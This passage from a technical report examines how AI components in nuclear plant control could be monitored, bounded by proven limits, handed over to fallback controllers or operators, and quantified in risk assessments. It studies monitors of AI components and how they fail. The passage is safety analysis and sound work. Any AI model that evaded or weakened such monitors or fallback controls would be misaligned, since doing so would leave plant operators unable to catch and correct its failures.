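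Adelard advises against relying heavily on out-of-distribution monitors. All such methods assume that the training data have the same distribution as the data the plant will produce, which is the assumption most in doubt when something unusual happens. Engineers could instead let the AI run only on inputs they have tested. That is safer, but the AI then can't handle new cases, which is often the reason for using it.

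### How limits, switches and updates go wrong

A limit on outputs can prevent one hazard and cause another. The rule in the table keeps feedwater close to steam flow, which protects a steam generator that is losing water during swell. If a steam pipe breaks, steam flow rises sharply, and the same rule forces in more cold water and overcools the reactor coolant. A signal that shuts off feedwater after a break must therefore override the limit. Adelard also notes that staying within safe limits does not show that an AI component performs well, because a random number generator could do the same.

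Detecting drift requires something to compare the AI's output with. For the feedwater network, staff can see how far the water level is from its target. Drift is harder to detect in the network that estimates a pump bearing's temperature, because a growing gap between estimate and measurement could mean either a drifting model or a worn bearing. Drift that affects only rare conditions stays hidden until the plant enters them. Training a model on a wider range of conditions can make it more resistant to drift, but may make it less accurate in normal operation.

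Switching between controllers can leave none in control. A standby controller usually copies the current valve signal so that the flow does not jump when it takes over. In the NRC's feedwater study, both computers could end up copying the signal at once, leaving neither in control. The analysis by Mascherona and colleagues adds that the machine may monitor the wrong triggers, stop monitoring before the transfer is complete, or request a takeover when the process is already in a critical phase.

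CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC point out that operators can usually spot a faulty instrument by comparing channels or checking another instrument. These checks can reveal an AI fault only if independent readings reach the operator without the AI filtering or summarising them.

Reverting to an earlier version of a model is not always safe. If developers retrained the feedwater network because the plant had installed a new feedwater heater, the old version would be wrong for the new heater. Conventional control might then be the only safe choice until they finish testing the update.

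### Monitors and the price of false alarms

Adelard groups automatic checks on AI into three kinds of monitor. Environment monitors check that the inputs and surroundings are within the range where the AI should work. Behaviour monitors check its outputs against fixed limits. Health monitors check for signs of trouble inside the model, such as low confidence or an output that changes a lot when the input changes slightly. Health monitors are the hardest to trust, because they are usually part of the AI or depend on its outputs, and so may share its faults.

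The monitors should keep the AI in conditions where it is both safe and effective. For the feedwater network, the safe region might be all water levels between the two trip limits. The effective region would be the conditions where tests have shown that the network controls the level well, for example with feedwater above 180°C. The conditions normally expected at the plant, which Adelard calls the operational envelope, should lie inside both regions.

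Suppose a feedwater heater fails and the water temperature drops to 150°C while the level is still normal. The plant is still in the safe region but has left the effective region, so an environment monitor can hand control to the previous controller before the level changes. A behaviour monitor alone may not react until the level is close to a limit, which leaves the previous controller less time to recover. The effective region may also have gaps between the tested conditions.

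Engineers have to decide how sensitive each monitor should be. A more sensitive monitor misses fewer failures but raises more false alarms, each of which can cause an unnecessary transfer of control. In the worked example, overfilling the steam generator is ten times as likely to lead to core damage as an ordinary turbine trip. A monitor therefore reduces the risk of core damage only if it causes fewer than ten ordinary trips for each overfilling it prevents.

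Suppose the network would overfill the steam generator once in ten years and the monitor always prevents it, but the monitor also hands over control needlessly once a week. That makes about 520 false alarms for each real one. If one needless transfer in 100 disturbs the water level enough to trip the plant, the monitor causes about five trips in ten years and is worth having. If one in 20 trips the plant, the monitor causes 26 trips, and the plant would be safer without it. Engineers can reduce false alarms by averaging the readings over a longer period, but the monitor then reacts more slowly to a real failure.

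### Unproven AI inside proven limits

*Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) argues that it is better to arrange a system so that safety does not depend on the AI than to try to prove that the AI component is safe, as engineers often do. Testing alone cannot demonstrate the reliability that a safety-critical system needs. To prove more, engineers have to restrict the AI's design or training, which takes away some of the ability that made it attractive.

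A nuclear plant is well suited to this approach because it already has a separate protection system. Winther and Fredriksen propose keeping the previous controller as well. In every control cycle, a monitor checks the state of the plant and selects either the AI or the previous controller for the next cycle. The plant's owner then has to show only that the AI and the monitor cannot interfere with the protection system. The AI can continue learning because the safety argument does not depend on its internal workings.

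Others reach similar conclusions. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC suggest using the simplest possible technology alongside AI to stop unknown failures from causing harm. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) proposes treating AI components as untrusted black boxes and checking them from outside while they run. Bye says the safety claim may rest on traditional systems if the AI has limited inputs and outputs. This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it appears, because Bloomfield and Rushby cite Winther and Fredriksen's paper, and Bye works at the same Norwegian institute as Winther and Fredriksen.

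The argument is harder to make when the previous controller is also the only thing that keeps the process safe. Engineers must show that the monitor will hand over control in time, that the previous controller can recover from that point, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can prevent the recovery. Winther and Fredriksen say this depends on how fast the process can change.

A falling water level shows why. The monitor must hand over while there is still enough water for it to react and for the previous controller to stop the fall:

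handover level = lowest safe level + rate of fall × (monitor's delay + controller's recovery time)

Suppose the lowest safe level is 20 percent, the monitor takes 5 seconds and the controller takes 15. If the level can fall by 1 percentage point per second, the handover must happen at 40 percent. With a normal level of 50 percent, the level can fall only 10 points under AI control before the handover. If the level can fall twice as fast, the handover point is 60 percent, which is above the normal level, so the arrangement cannot work.

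The hypothetical feedwater network avoids this problem because the reactor has a separate protection system. The claim that an unproven AI can be used safely inside proven limits seems right for a controller like this, with a few inputs, one output and a working predecessor. Engineers still have to prove that the limits are correct, which they can do only for hazards they have identified.

### Where conventional backup falls short

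Some AI components have no conventional predecessor. Bye describes a learned controller for a tank in the chemical industry, which engineers tried because a classic controller could not do the job. Once trained, it worked perfectly, but a plant that installed it would have no classic controller to fall back on. Adelard thinks this will be common with AI and that control will therefore usually have to pass to a person.

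Other components have outputs that nobody can bound in advance. A valve can open only between 0 and 100 percent, but a diagnostic assistant can produce any sentence. One such sentence, "The feedwater pumps are recovering", is dangerous when it is false. Engineers could compare it with a flow reading, but they cannot write a check for every sentence the assistant might produce. An AI that plans long sequences of actions poses a similar problem. Adelard doubts that anyone could list all the possible sequences, so a monitor could react only once the plant was already getting into trouble.

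Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the check on such a component may itself need AI. They want checkers that differ from the component and are demonstrably more reliable. The studies of shared errors between separately trained models suggest that such checkers will be hard to build. They are easier to build when an answer is simpler to check than to find, as when engineers can run an AI's plan on a simulator before they carry it out. The engineers may then be able to use an AI that is often wrong, provided the simulator catches its mistakes. But control room operators may not have time to run a simulation, and CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC acknowledge that in some uses conventional technology may be unable to prevent the consequences of an AI failure.

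An AI component may also be less isolated than it looks. Bye asks what criteria would show that a system is confined and warns of hidden links between maintenance and operation. The turbine maintenance tool is one such link.

Needless trips caused by an AI component also affect safety, because every reactor trip requires other equipment to remove the decay heat. Winther and Fredriksen separate the two, saying that when unexpected AI behaviour triggers the safety functions, the result is a reliability problem, which is preferable to a safety problem. But in the overfilling example, the AI added to the risk of core damage even though the protection system worked.

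Plants should therefore limit how often an AI component may cause a trip, although confirming that the component stays within the limit will take a long time. To show with 95 percent confidence that it causes less than one trip in ten years on average, a single plant would have to run for about 30 years without a trip caused by the AI. Ten similar plants using the same version could show this in about three years.

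## New operator actions and how they go wrong

Some AI components have no conventional controller as a backup, so when one fails the crew has to do its job. The crew must notice that the AI is wrong, decide to distrust it, take control, do the task by hand, and judge when to give control back. Operators already take over from conventional controllers, but those usually fail with an alarm or in a way that a procedure describes. An AI component may fail without an alarm and in a way that no procedure covers.

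### How analysts find the important actions

An important human action is an operator action that risk assessment or deterministic analysis shows to matter for safety. Deterministic analyses examine a prescribed set of accidents regardless of how likely they are. Under NUREG-0711, the NRC's guide for reviewing human factors in plant design, applicants look for these actions in the PRA, the deterministic accident analyses, and studies of what happens if a shared fault disables the digital protection system. Any of these may assume that an operator acts at a certain point. Designers then give those actions extra attention when they plan displays, procedures and training.

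PRA analysts rank actions with two ratios:

risk achievement worth = core damage frequency if the action always fails ÷ present frequency

risk reduction worth = present frequency ÷ core damage frequency if the action never fails

Suppose the plant in the worked example has a total core damage frequency of 10 per million years, of which the turbine trip sequence contributes 1.2. If the crew always failed to start feed and bleed, the sequence would contribute 60 and the total would be 68.8, which gives a risk achievement worth of 6.9. If the crew never failed, the total would be 8.8, which gives a risk reduction worth of 1.14.

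Hu, Qiu and colleagues (2016), in *Identification of Important Human Actions*, applied these ratios to a large Chinese plant that relies on its operators less than most plants do. They counted an action as important if its risk achievement worth was above 3 or its risk reduction worth was above 1.1, so feed and bleed in the example would meet both thresholds. They also repeated the calculation with lower thresholds, assuming that the plant's non-safety equipment had failed. They identified 20 actions this way. A panel of specialists added six more that were complex or left operators little time. Another six came from the accident analyses and one from the study of shared digital faults, for a total of 33.

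The results depended heavily on which equipment the team assumed was working. One action was to recognise that the core needs high-pressure cooling after a loss of main feedwater. It met neither threshold in the ordinary calculation, but its risk achievement worth was 32 when the team assumed the non-safety equipment had failed. Analysts could treat AI the same way by assuming the AI component is wrong, repeating the calculation and seeing which actions rank higher.

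### Why a conventional plant's list misses some

A PRA can rank only the operator actions it includes. Suppose the learned feedwater controller starts to overfill its steam generator twice in ten years, and the crew takes over in time on one of those occasions by switching it off. The overfilling they don't stop adds 1.2 per million years to core damage frequency, as calculated earlier, and raises the total from 10 to 11.2. If the crew never took over in time, the total would be 12.4, so the takeover's risk achievement worth is only 1.11. If they always did, the total would return to 10, which gives a risk reduction worth of 1.12, just enough to count as important. An analyst can calculate these figures only after adding the overfilling to the model.

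The NRC guide says that operators' duties include monitoring automatic systems, detecting their failures and assuming manual control, and it tells designers to analyse those tasks. Anyone who modifies a plant must also check whether the change creates new important actions. A careful designer who followed the guide would probably identify the manual takeover of the feedwater controller. But the designer could still miss it, because the list of important actions is compiled from the PRA and the accident analyses, which may not include the controller's failure.

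Existing analyses also tend to measure the operator's available time from an alarm. In two of the accidents that Hu and colleagues examined, the operator opens a vent 30 or 45 minutes after a signal that the coolant level is too high. In a third, plain water slowly dilutes the boron that helps to restrain the chain reaction. The automatic rod controller compensates by inserting control rods, which sets off at least three alarms. The operator then has at least two hours to respond. A learned controller might compensate without setting off an alarm, for instance by many small adjustments that each stay within limits. The analysis would then have to measure the available time from the start of the disturbance.

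Some important actions take place long before an accident. In *Important Human Actions for Advanced Reactors*, Park, Mortenson and colleagues (2025) warn that the NRC's method for reviewing changed human actions may miss work such as reopening valves after a test or calibrating instruments, because these tasks can be critical even when their importance values are low. With AI, equivalent errors outside the control room include installing the wrong version of a model or failing to tell its developers about a new feedwater heater.

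The same method can also overstate risk. It assigns actions to high, medium or low risk levels, which determine how closely the NRC examines them. Park and colleagues report that in a pilot it gave far more conservative results than other risk assessments. A plant that added every conceivable AI takeover to its list would have a similar problem. Designers and trainers have limited time, and a list with hundreds of entries would not help them decide where to spend it.

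### From the first suspicion to manual control and back

**Noticing that the AI is wrong.** Adelard distinguishes suspecting that something is wrong from realising that there is an error. Suspicion depends heavily on the operator's experience. An operator of the feedwater controller might notice that the valve is open wider than usual for the reactor's power, although the water level is still normal. To confirm that there is an error, the operator needs a reading that the AI has not processed, such as one from a separate flow meter. Adelard wants operators to raise such concerns even if an investigation finds no fault. A crew that is criticised for false alarms will raise fewer concerns.

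Operators who notice a discrepancy must still decide whether the controller is wrong. During swell, when the level reading is misleadingly high, a controller that correctly adds water looks to the crew just like one that is overfilling the steam generator. The crew can tell the two apart by comparing steam flow with feedwater flow, if they think of it and have time. A procedure could speed up this decision by setting a fixed difference between the two flows at which the crew takes over without first finding the cause.

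That trade-off is reasonable in an accident. Adelard distinguishes controlling an error, which means stopping it from doing more harm, from explaining and correcting it. The crew has to control the error within minutes, but engineers can explain and correct it the following week.

**Taking control.** How the crew takes over depends on how work is divided between people and the machine. The NRC guide lists five levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. In operation by consent, the machine waits for approval before acting. In operation by exception, it acts unless the operator objects. If the operator is busy elsewhere and doesn't respond, a wrong action is stopped under operation by consent but goes through under operation by exception, where the operator has to spot the error before the machine acts. The transfer of control can also fail, as it did with the control rods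 at Arkansas Nuclear One.

**Doing the task by hand.** The crew takes over a plant that the AI has been adjusting. Park and colleagues point out that operators must first understand what the automation has done and then correct the problem manually, which adds complexity when they may know less than usual about the plant's state. Suppose the feedwater valve has been sticking for a month and the network, without learning anything new, has kept the level steady by commanding wider openings. An operator who sets the valve to the old procedure's opening will get too little water. A display of the network's recent commands next to the normal ones would show the difference, if someone designed it before the failure.

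Manual control also occupies an operator, and the NRC guide warns that extra demands from one task may affect the crew's ability to carry out other important actions. If the operator who is now watching the water level is also the one who would start feed and bleed, the AI failure has made both actions less reliable. Operators may also have lost some manual skill through lack of practice.

**Giving control back.** Before returning control to the network, the crew needs to know why it failed and whether that condition has passed. A steady water level shows that the crew has the plant under control, but not that the network has recovered. If cold feedwater caused the failure, the temperature must be back within the range that the engineers tested. The plant could also let the network calculate valve positions for an hour without moving the valve, and compare them with the operator's. But agreement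 in calm conditions is weak evidence, because the network probably worked well in them before it failed.

Returning control to the automation too early can force a second takeover, perhaps with less water in the steam generator than before. Returning it too late keeps an operator occupied with a task that people may do less steadily than the automation. The NRC guide calls for designers to identify what indicates that the operation of each high-level plant function can or should end. Designers could set the same kind of criterion for ending manual fallback, so that a tired crew does not have to invent one.

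### A takeover against the clock

Suppose the feedwater controller begins to supply slightly too much water, and the crew has 20 minutes before the water level reaches the limit at which the protection system trips the turbine. In one case, a monitor raises an alarm after a few minutes; in the other, no alarm sounds and an operator eventually notices the rising level. The times in this example are invented.

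| Step | Minutes with an alarm | Minutes without one |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the AI is wrong | 6 | 12 |
| Decide to distrust it | 4 | 4 |
| Take control | 1 | 1 |
| Restore the level by hand | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 16 | 22 |
| Margin, out of 20 minutes | 4 | −2 |

The crew with the alarm finishes four minutes early. The crew without it performs just as well after noticing the failure but finishes two minutes late. The last three steps take 10 minutes, so a crew must notice the failure within 10 minutes of its start to finish on time.

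The table also shows where improvement would help. If training cut the manual step from five minutes to three, responding to the silent failure would take exactly 20 minutes, which leaves no margin. If an independent display cut detection from 12 minutes to 7, the total would be 17 minutes. A procedure with a fixed takeover condition might cut the decision from four minutes to one. Practice at the controls is valuable, but in this example most of the time passes before the crew begins the manual step.

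The NRC sets conditions for such estimates. Analysts must derive the time available from the plant's physical behaviour, and the time required from a documented sequence of steps, including diagnosing the problem and choosing a response. They must add a margin and justify its size. They may count only alarms, displays and controls that would work in the accident. With AI, this last condition is easy to break, because the crew's display may depend on the same faulty sensor as the network. An analyst who overlooked this would greatly underestimate the detection time.

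The steps are also not independent, because an assistant that keeps giving a fluent but wrong explanation for the open valve may lengthen both detection and decision. Crews also differ in speed. If 16 minutes is an average, some crews will need more than 20 even with the alarm, so a four-minute margin can be adequate for most crews but too small for the slowest.

### New errors

Researchers call a required action left undone an error of omission, and a wrong or unnecessary action an error of commission. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, trace the distinction to Alan Swain, a pioneer of human reliability analysis (HRA). AI can cause both kinds:

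| Error | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Following wrong advice | An assistant says that a healthy feedwater pump is about to seize, and the crew stops it | The crew removes equipment that the plant needs |
| Rejecting right advice | The crew switches off the network because it adds water while the level reading rises | The steam generator loses water |
| Not acting because the AI was silent | A diagnostic tool shows no fault, and nobody checks the falling flow | The crew starts feed and bleed too late |

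The categories can overlap. If a crew waits because an assistant wrongly reports that the feedwater pumps are recovering, it has followed wrong advice, but the resulting error is an omission. Analysts who record only "feed and bleed not started" would miss the cause, and so would not see that a second operator reading the same screen would probably make the same mistake.

Reducing one type of error can increase another. Suppose an AI assistant gives 1,000 recommendations, 10 of them wrong. A crew that accepts everything makes 10 errors. A more suspicious crew might catch half of the wrong ones but also reject 5 percent of the 990 right ones, for a total of about 55 errors. The suspicious crew may still be safer if following a wrong recommendation could damage the core and rejecting a right one only causes a delay. In an accident, though, the crew may not have time for that delay. Telling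 operators to trust the AI less is therefore poor guidance without specifying when.

A tool's silence is harder to handle than its advice, because it gives the crew nothing to evaluate. After 300 shifts in which the tool was correctly silent, the crew learns to assume that no message means no fault. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) proposes classifying failures between people and automation by their mechanism, using an older division of human behaviour into practised skill, learned rules and reasoning from knowledge. In those terms, the crew has learned a rule that works almost every day. A message such as "no fault found in feedwater; steam pipes not checked" would at least show them where the rule doesn't apply.

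### What experiments with operators have found

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately, or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Much of the nuclear evidence concerns conventional automation and digital displays, so it applies to AI only indirectly.

*Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* (Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) describes two simulator studies of emergency procedures at a pressurised water reactor, run by NRC and university researchers. Participants acted as reactor operators in crews of three. The researchers compared operation by consent with operation by exception, and measured performance, workload, trust and physical signals such as brain activity and heart rhythm. More automation made some responses faster but did not consistently reduce workload. In some scenarios, operation by exception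 increased workload and time pressure, particularly in simpler tasks.

Trust did not differ significantly overall between the two levels of automation and depended more on the person. Trust measured before the tasks predicted how participants used and judged the automation. Watkins and colleagues also suggest that people who expect automation to be perfect may respond to it differently from others. If so, one crew could take much longer than another to distrust the same wrong output, even with the same displays and procedures.

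Other experiments cast doubt on the well-known lumberjack model, which predicts that more automation improves routine work but makes people perform worse when they take over after it fails. The name comes from the idea that taller trees fall harder. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) re-examined four nuclear simulator studies and did not find the predicted pattern.

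In the most relevant of these, from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators helped when systems failed. The researchers looked for moments when operators had lost track of the plant, using performance scores, recordings, interviews and a button that an expert observer pressed. They identified 17 probable cases, had experts analyse them, and concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent. In a 2002 study, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no detectable effect on participants' handling of failures, awareness of the plant or workload. The slides describe those participants as mostly engineers in one place and as licensed operators in another. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the model again with expert operators in a full-scope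 simulator and concluded that the trade-offs were absent.

These results are a good reason not to assume that a crew will fail just because a plant is highly automated, but they are weaker evidence about silent AI failures. A small experiment can miss a real effect, especially if it relies on operators' own reports of how well they understood the plant. The operators in the 2009 study were also unfamiliar with automation that ran the whole plant, which may have kept them alert. A crew that has worked with a reliable tool for three years could behave differently, and a short experiment cannot easily reproduce that experience.

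Xiao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Interface-Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms*, studied 59 events reported at working Chinese plants from 2021 to 2025. Problems with digital interfaces, such as confusing labels or layouts, contributed to 42.6 percent of them. The odds that staff had deviated from a procedure were 2.35 times as high when an interface problem was involved. For example, if staff deviated in half of the events without an interface problem, they would have deviated in about 70 percent of the events with one. With only 59 events, chance could plausibly explain a difference of this size. The records probably also leave out confusion that operators resolved before it had consequences.

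A procedure may tell an operator to act when a display shows a certain state, but the operator may interpret the display differently. In simulator tests by Xiao and colleagues, confusion over meaning accounted for 27.3 percent of the errors that the interface caused. The study was about screens, not AI, but AI could make this problem worse. An assistant that rephrases its description of the plant each time would give operators more wordings to misread.

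Research on decision support has often focused on its benefits. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) summarises an experiment in which 32 graduate students, with backgrounds like those of new operators, used a system that identified the right procedure for an abnormal event. The system improved performance and reduced mental burden, but this average benefit does not show how the students would respond to wrong advice.

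The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment outside the nuclear industry in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude towards AI. Similarly, a plant operator is more likely to check a water level if it means glancing at a separate gauge than if it means telephoning a colleague in another building.

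Experts seem less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine had recruited online workers, who had little knowledge of the task and no stake in the result. The evidence of bias was much weaker in studies where experts did realistic work, and these included all four that found none. Licensed operators are experts with a great deal at stake, so the figures from online workers probably overstate how often operators would accept a wrong output. But experts may still be misled when checking the output takes too long, or when the tool uses information that they cannot easily verify.

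### How three HRA methods would represent these errors

Errors of commission, in which an operator takes a wrong action, were a problem for analysts long before AI. In 1992, the NRC began a project at Brookhaven National Laboratory to improve human reliability analysis, including ways to characterise wrong actions and represent dependence between human errors. Both matter for AI because a convincing but wrong output can lead an operator to take a wrong action and also mislead the colleague who is supposed to catch the error.

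In the earlier example, the assistant's output wrongly indicates that the feedwater pumps are recovering, while the crew has perhaps half an hour to start feed and bleed. Three NRC methods would each treat such an output differently.

SPAR-H, the simplest, divides a task into diagnosis and action. The analyst starts from a standard error probability for each and multiplies it by factors for eight conditions, including the time available, stress, training and the quality of the interface. An analyst who already knows that the message will be false could represent it as a misleading interface, which raises the probability of error. Otherwise, a clear and helpful assistant counts as a good interface and lowers that probability, although its clarity is also a reason the crew would believe it. The eight conditions do not include trust in automation.

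According to the NRC, analysts using ATHEANA first search for "error-forcing contexts", which are situations that make an unsafe action likely, and experts then estimate the probability of that action. Here the context might be a stuck flow sensor, an assistant that reads it, a crew that has had good experience with the assistant, and a natural reluctance to start feed and bleed, which spills reactor coolant into the containment building. Waiting would seem sensible to that crew. ATHEANA is therefore the best of the three at explaining why a competent crew would follow wrong advice, or reject right advice during swell. Its weakness is that it relies on expert judgement. Few experts have seen an AI component fail in a control room, and they can't describe the context of a failure that nobody has thought of.

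IDHEAS-ECA, the newest method, divides a human action into mental functions such as detecting information, understanding it and deciding what to do. A silent failure is a problem of detection, and the false message about the pumps is one of understanding. The method also treats running out of time separately from making a mistake, so the 22-minute takeover would appear as a lack of time even though the crew made no wrong decision. The analyst can also see which function a new display or procedure would improve.

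IDHEAS-ECA lacks evidence for the new conditions. Xiao and colleagues say that it often has no plant-specific data on complex interactions between people and interfaces. They also criticise existing methods for treating interfaces and procedures as separate influences when one can make the other worse. A machine-learning assistant adds a third influence, since it may select the procedure and summarise the display. If all three depend on the same false reading, multiplying separate factors for each would treat one problem as three.

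*Human Reliability Analysis*, an informal online reference page, suggests using the teamwork part of IDHEAS-ECA to model cooperation between people and AI. This has some appeal because an AI assistant takes part in the crew's discussion. But the assistant may be unable to do things a second operator can, such as walk to another panel, admit to being unsure or remember last week's maintenance. An analyst who gives both the same credit may therefore be counting a check that doesn't exist. Before giving the assistant any credit, the analyst should establish which readings it uses and whether the crew has others.

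The NRC has noted the common criticism that HRA methods with different assumptions can produce different results, even for familiar tasks. For the false message about the pumps, a SPAR-H analyst might rate the interface as good, while an ATHEANA team might describe a situation likely to mislead the crew. The disagreement would be useful if it led them to ask what the crew could see besides the assistant's message.

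## Putting AI failures into the probability calculation

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) needs a probability for every failure it includes, but as of 2024 the Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators knew of no method for calculating one for an AI component. Researchers have since proposed ways to estimate some of the quantities involved, such as how far an input lies from the training data or how likely a busy operator is to make a mistake. Judging by their published results, none has produced a validated figure that a plant could use in its PRA.

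The contribution of conventional digital equipment to risk is also hard to quantify, because plants have limited operating experience with it and no consistent way of classifying its failures, according to *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026). In June 2026, the NRC published a fuller study of that experience, *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (Liu and Ma, 2026).

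For ordinary software, analysts can at least look at how people wrote it. BAHAMAS, an Idaho method described by Shorthill and colleagues, starts from the probability that developers make mistakes in each task, then adjusts for the number of reviews and how thoroughly the tests cover the program. This doesn't work for a shortcut that an AI system learned, because no developer wrote it.

### How much failure-free testing proves

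Engineers could instead test the component many times and count its failures. If it fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. To claim a failure probability below 0.0001 per demand, engineers therefore need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 47,000 in total.

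PRA analysts usually enter an average estimate rather than the upper limit. One common Bayesian estimate adds half a failure and one trial to the record, so 30,000 trials without a failure give 0.5/30,001, or about 0.000017. This is about one-sixth of the upper limit, but it depends on the same trials and the same assumptions about them.

Collecting 30,000 trials from real accidents would take about 320 years, even if each of the 94 US reactors had one relevant event a year. Simulators can supply that many, but the 3/n rule holds only if the trials are independent and resemble the demands the component will meet in service.

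An AI's outputs during a single accident are not independent trials. A network that makes a diagnosis every second produces 600 in a ten-minute accident, but if the first is wrong, most of the others probably will be too. Engineers therefore have to count the whole accident as one trial, so 30,000 correct diagnoses might amount to only 50 trials, which give an upper limit of 6 percent on the probability of a wrong diagnosis in an accident.

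Rare accidents make the tests unrepresentative. Suppose a component passes 30,000 tests, but 1 percent of real demands are of a kind the tests left out, and it fails on half of those. Its true failure probability is then at least 0.005, fifty times the claimed limit of 0.0001.

Drift and retraining limit how long a test result stays valid. A component that the crew uses ten times a day would take about eight years to reach 30,000 uses. If the plant replaces a heater in the fourth year, the results from before then come from a plant with different equipment, and if the developers retrain the model every year, only the results since the last retraining apply to the current model. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC note that earlier confirmation of performance can quickly become obsolete when a system adapts to new data.

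The regulators conclude that testing alone cannot give significant assurance for most AI systems. That seems right for an AI adviser that has to handle any accident. But the 3/n limit is useful for a network with a few inputs, frozen weights and a monitor that keeps it within the tested range, provided that the test cases come from that range.

### A diagnostic adviser in an event tree

Suppose a plant gives its crew an AI adviser that identifies the accident in progress and recommends a response. The analyst wants the probability that the crew responds wrongly or too late. All the numbers in this example are invented.

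Without an adviser, crews fail 1 percent of the time. With it, they fail only 0.4 percent of the time when its diagnosis is right. The AI is wrong in 2 percent of cases, and crews then fail 30 percent of the time. The total is:

0.98 × 0.004 + 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.00992

The AI adviser is right 98 percent of the time, and when it is right, it more than halves crew failures. But it lowers the overall failure probability only from 0.01 to 0.00992. About 60 percent of the remaining failures come from the 2 percent of cases in which the adviser is wrong.

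Now suppose that the adviser is unavailable 5 percent of the time, and that crews who have come to rely on it fail 3 percent of the time without it:

| Branch | Probability of the branch | Crew failure probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI available and right | 0.931 | 0.004 | 0.0037 |
| AI available and wrong | 0.019 | 0.30 | 0.0057 |
| AI unavailable | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.0015 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.0109 |

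The plant is now slightly worse off than with no AI. An analyst who compared crews with and without the adviser only on days when the adviser worked properly would have reported a 60 percent improvement.

The result depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong and how often crews then fail. The next table varies both and keeps everything else the same.

| AI wrong in | Crews fail in 10% of those cases | 30% | 60% |
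|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of cases | 0.0062 | 0.0081 | 0.0110 |
| 2% of cases | 0.0071 | 0.0109 | 0.0166 |
| 5% of cases | 0.0099 | 0.0194 | 0.0336 |

Only four of the nine combinations give a probability below the original 0.01, and the highest is more than five times the lowest. An AI that is wrong in 2 percent of cases helps only if crews fail in fewer than about 25 percent of the cases it gets wrong.

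The two quantities may also affect each other. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) argues from evidence in aviation, medicine and nuclear work that even highly accurate systems lead experts to check less and miss more errors. Suppose a better model halves the AI's error rate to 1 percent, but crews trust it more and fail in 60 percent of the cases where it is wrong. The total in the table goes from 0.0109 to 0.0110, so the crews' extra trust cancels the benefit of the better model.

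### What an average leaves out

An AI component is likely to be wrong more often in unusual accidents, and a single error rate of 2 percent does not show this. Suppose 95 percent of accidents are ordinary and the AI is wrong in 0.5 percent of them, but it is wrong in 30.5 percent of the unusual ones, so its average error rate is still 2 percent. When the adviser is available, crews fail in about 0.5 percent of ordinary accidents and about 9 percent of unusual ones, which averages to about 1 percent. A PRA that used this average for every accident would understate crew failure in the unusual ones by a factor of nine.

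Unavailability also varies between accidents. A loss of electrical power could start an accident and also shut down the computers that run the adviser. For that accident, the analyst should use the crew's failure probability without the AI, which is 3 percent, even if the adviser works 95 percent of the time over a year. Analysts should therefore estimate these probabilities separately for each accident sequence, or at least for each group of similar sequences.

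Finding out how often the AI is wrong in rare accidents could take thousands of realistic cases, but a plant could get a rough estimate of how often crews fail when it is wrong from 20 simulator sessions. If 20 crews were each given a wrong diagnosis and six failed, the estimate would be 30 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 12 to 54 percent. The total for the adviser would then lie between about 0.0075 and 0.0155. Crews in a simulator may be more alert than crews on an ordinary night shift, so the true failure rate could be higher.

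### Scoring each output by its distance from the training data

Idaho National Laboratory has tried to estimate the reliability of each output as the AI produces it. Shorthill and colleagues describe a method called DARE (Data Auditing for Reliability Evaluation) for control systems that use machine learning. It compares each new case with the most similar examples in the training data. If it uses three examples, the score is:

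score = Q × (K₁ + K₂ + K₃) ÷ 3

Q is the model's performance on its training data, from 0 to 1. Each K measures how close the new case is to one training example and falls from 1 for an exact match towards 0. Engineers choose how quickly K falls. At one of the settings tested, a 10°C difference in one temperature reduces K to 0.2. If the three examples differ from the new case only in that temperature, by 1, 2 and 6°C, the K values are about 0.85, 0.72 and 0.38. With Q set to 1, the score is 0.65. The control system accepts the output if the score is above a threshold, here 0.5, and otherwise uses a conventional method.

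The comparison includes the model's output as well as its inputs. In one of the team's examples, the training data included cases with similar coolant temperature and flow, but none of those cases had a fuel temperature of 690°C, so an estimate of 690°C would score zero.

The team tested DARE on simulations of EBR-II, an experimental reactor cooled by liquid sodium. A neural network trained on 125 simulated events estimated the peak temperature inside the fuel, which sensors generally cannot measure, while one of the two coolant pumps slowed down. They then tested the network on three sets of 255 events, each with 2,000 time steps, and counted an estimate as right if it was within 10°C of the simulated value.

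| Test set | Estimates that were wrong | Wrong estimates accepted by DARE | Right estimates rejected by DARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 16% | None | 11% |
| Hotter fuel | 21% | None | 60% or 68% |
| Colder fuel | 24% | None | 46% |

The Idaho report gives conflicting counts for the hotter set, so the table has two figures. In one count, none of the rejected estimates were wrong. In another, the network made 108,590 wrong estimates, and DARE must have rejected them all.

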